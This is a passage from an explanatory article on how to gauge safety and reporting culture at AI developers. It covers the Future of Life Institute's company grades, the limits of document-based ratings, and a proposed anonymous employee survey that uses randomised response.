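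Most of this research concerns minor injuries, which happen often enough to count. A survey can also detect a problem and still not prevent a catastrophe. In March 2010, the month before Transocean's Deepwater Horizon rig exploded, consultants from Lloyd's Register interviewed workers on the rig. Only about half said they could report a potentially risky situation without reprisal, according to The New York Times.

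### What outside raters can see

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) is the best-known outside rating of AI companies' safety practices. The institute is a nonprofit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from technology. For the July 2026 edition, its staff collected evidence on nine companies, and seven outside experts graded them. One of the 37 indicators is reporting culture, meaning whether employees feel safe raising concerns. The experts judged it from leaders' behaviour, past incidents and third-party evidence.

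The index publishes one grade for governance and accountability, which covers reporting culture and three other indicators. Anthropic got a B, OpenAI a C, Google DeepMind a C− and Meta a D+, while xAI, Mistral, DeepSeek and Z.ai failed. The experts could weight the indicators as they liked, so Anthropic's B might reflect its legal structure more than how its managers treat dissent. They did not rate Microsoft.

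Outside raters can compare a policy with publicly known events. For example, raters found Meta's whistleblowing policy reasonable but criticised the company for enforcing a non-disparagement agreement and suppressing dissent. They are much less likely to learn about an engineer who decided not to report a concern. The institute acknowledges that its focus on documented practices may undervalue safety culture, and that it cannot independently verify companies' claims. Its survey has 16 questions about whistleblowing, but companies answer them rather than employees, and only five of the nine companies responded.

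The evidence is also out of date for OpenAI. The institute stopped collecting it on 3 June 2026, before the attack on Hugging Face and the dismissal of the three safety researchers.

Ratings based on company documents can be even further from practice. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* gave xAI 50% on one part of risk culture for writing that it "seriously considers safety and security" while developing models, and gave Meta and Google DeepMind 10%. But the AI Safety Index found no evidence that xAI had a meaningful safety team. A company can improve a document-based score by adding a sentence to its framework, so the score is best read as a measure of stated values.

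### What a survey of AI developers would have to ask

No independent survey of safety climate at the leading AI developers appears to have been published. The open letter about slowing development, which 394 OpenAI employees signed, wasn't a survey of how their managers treated safety concerns.

A useful survey would ask about recent events as well as feelings, because "my company values safety" invites a loyal answer. It could include questions such as these:

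| Subject | Possible question |
|---|---|
| Pressure to launch | In the past six months, has your team shortened or skipped a safety test to meet a date? |
| Managers' reactions | What did your manager do the last time someone questioned a test result? |
| Silence | Have you kept a safety concern to yourself in the past year, and if so, why? |
| Career risk | Would asking for a delay harm your next performance review? |
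| Outside evaluators | Do you know what you are allowed to tell them? |

The survey should ask separately about information security and catastrophic risk. An outside body should run it, use the same questions at every company, and publish the response rate. Suppose 400 of 1,000 employees reply and 10% of them say they are afraid to raise concerns. If half of those who did not reply are also afraid, the true figure is 34% ((40 + 300) ÷ 1,000).

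Employees might still worry that someone could identify them, especially in a small team. Researchers can reduce this risk with randomised response. Each person privately flips a coin, answers "yes" on heads, and answers truthfully on tails. If 58 of 100 people say they have hidden a concern, about 50 of those answers come from the coin. The other eight come from the 50 people who answered truthfully, which suggests that 16% of staff have hidden one. Nobody can tell from a single "yes" whether that person has hidden a concern. The method needs a larger sample because the coin adds noise, but companies with thousands of employees could provide one.
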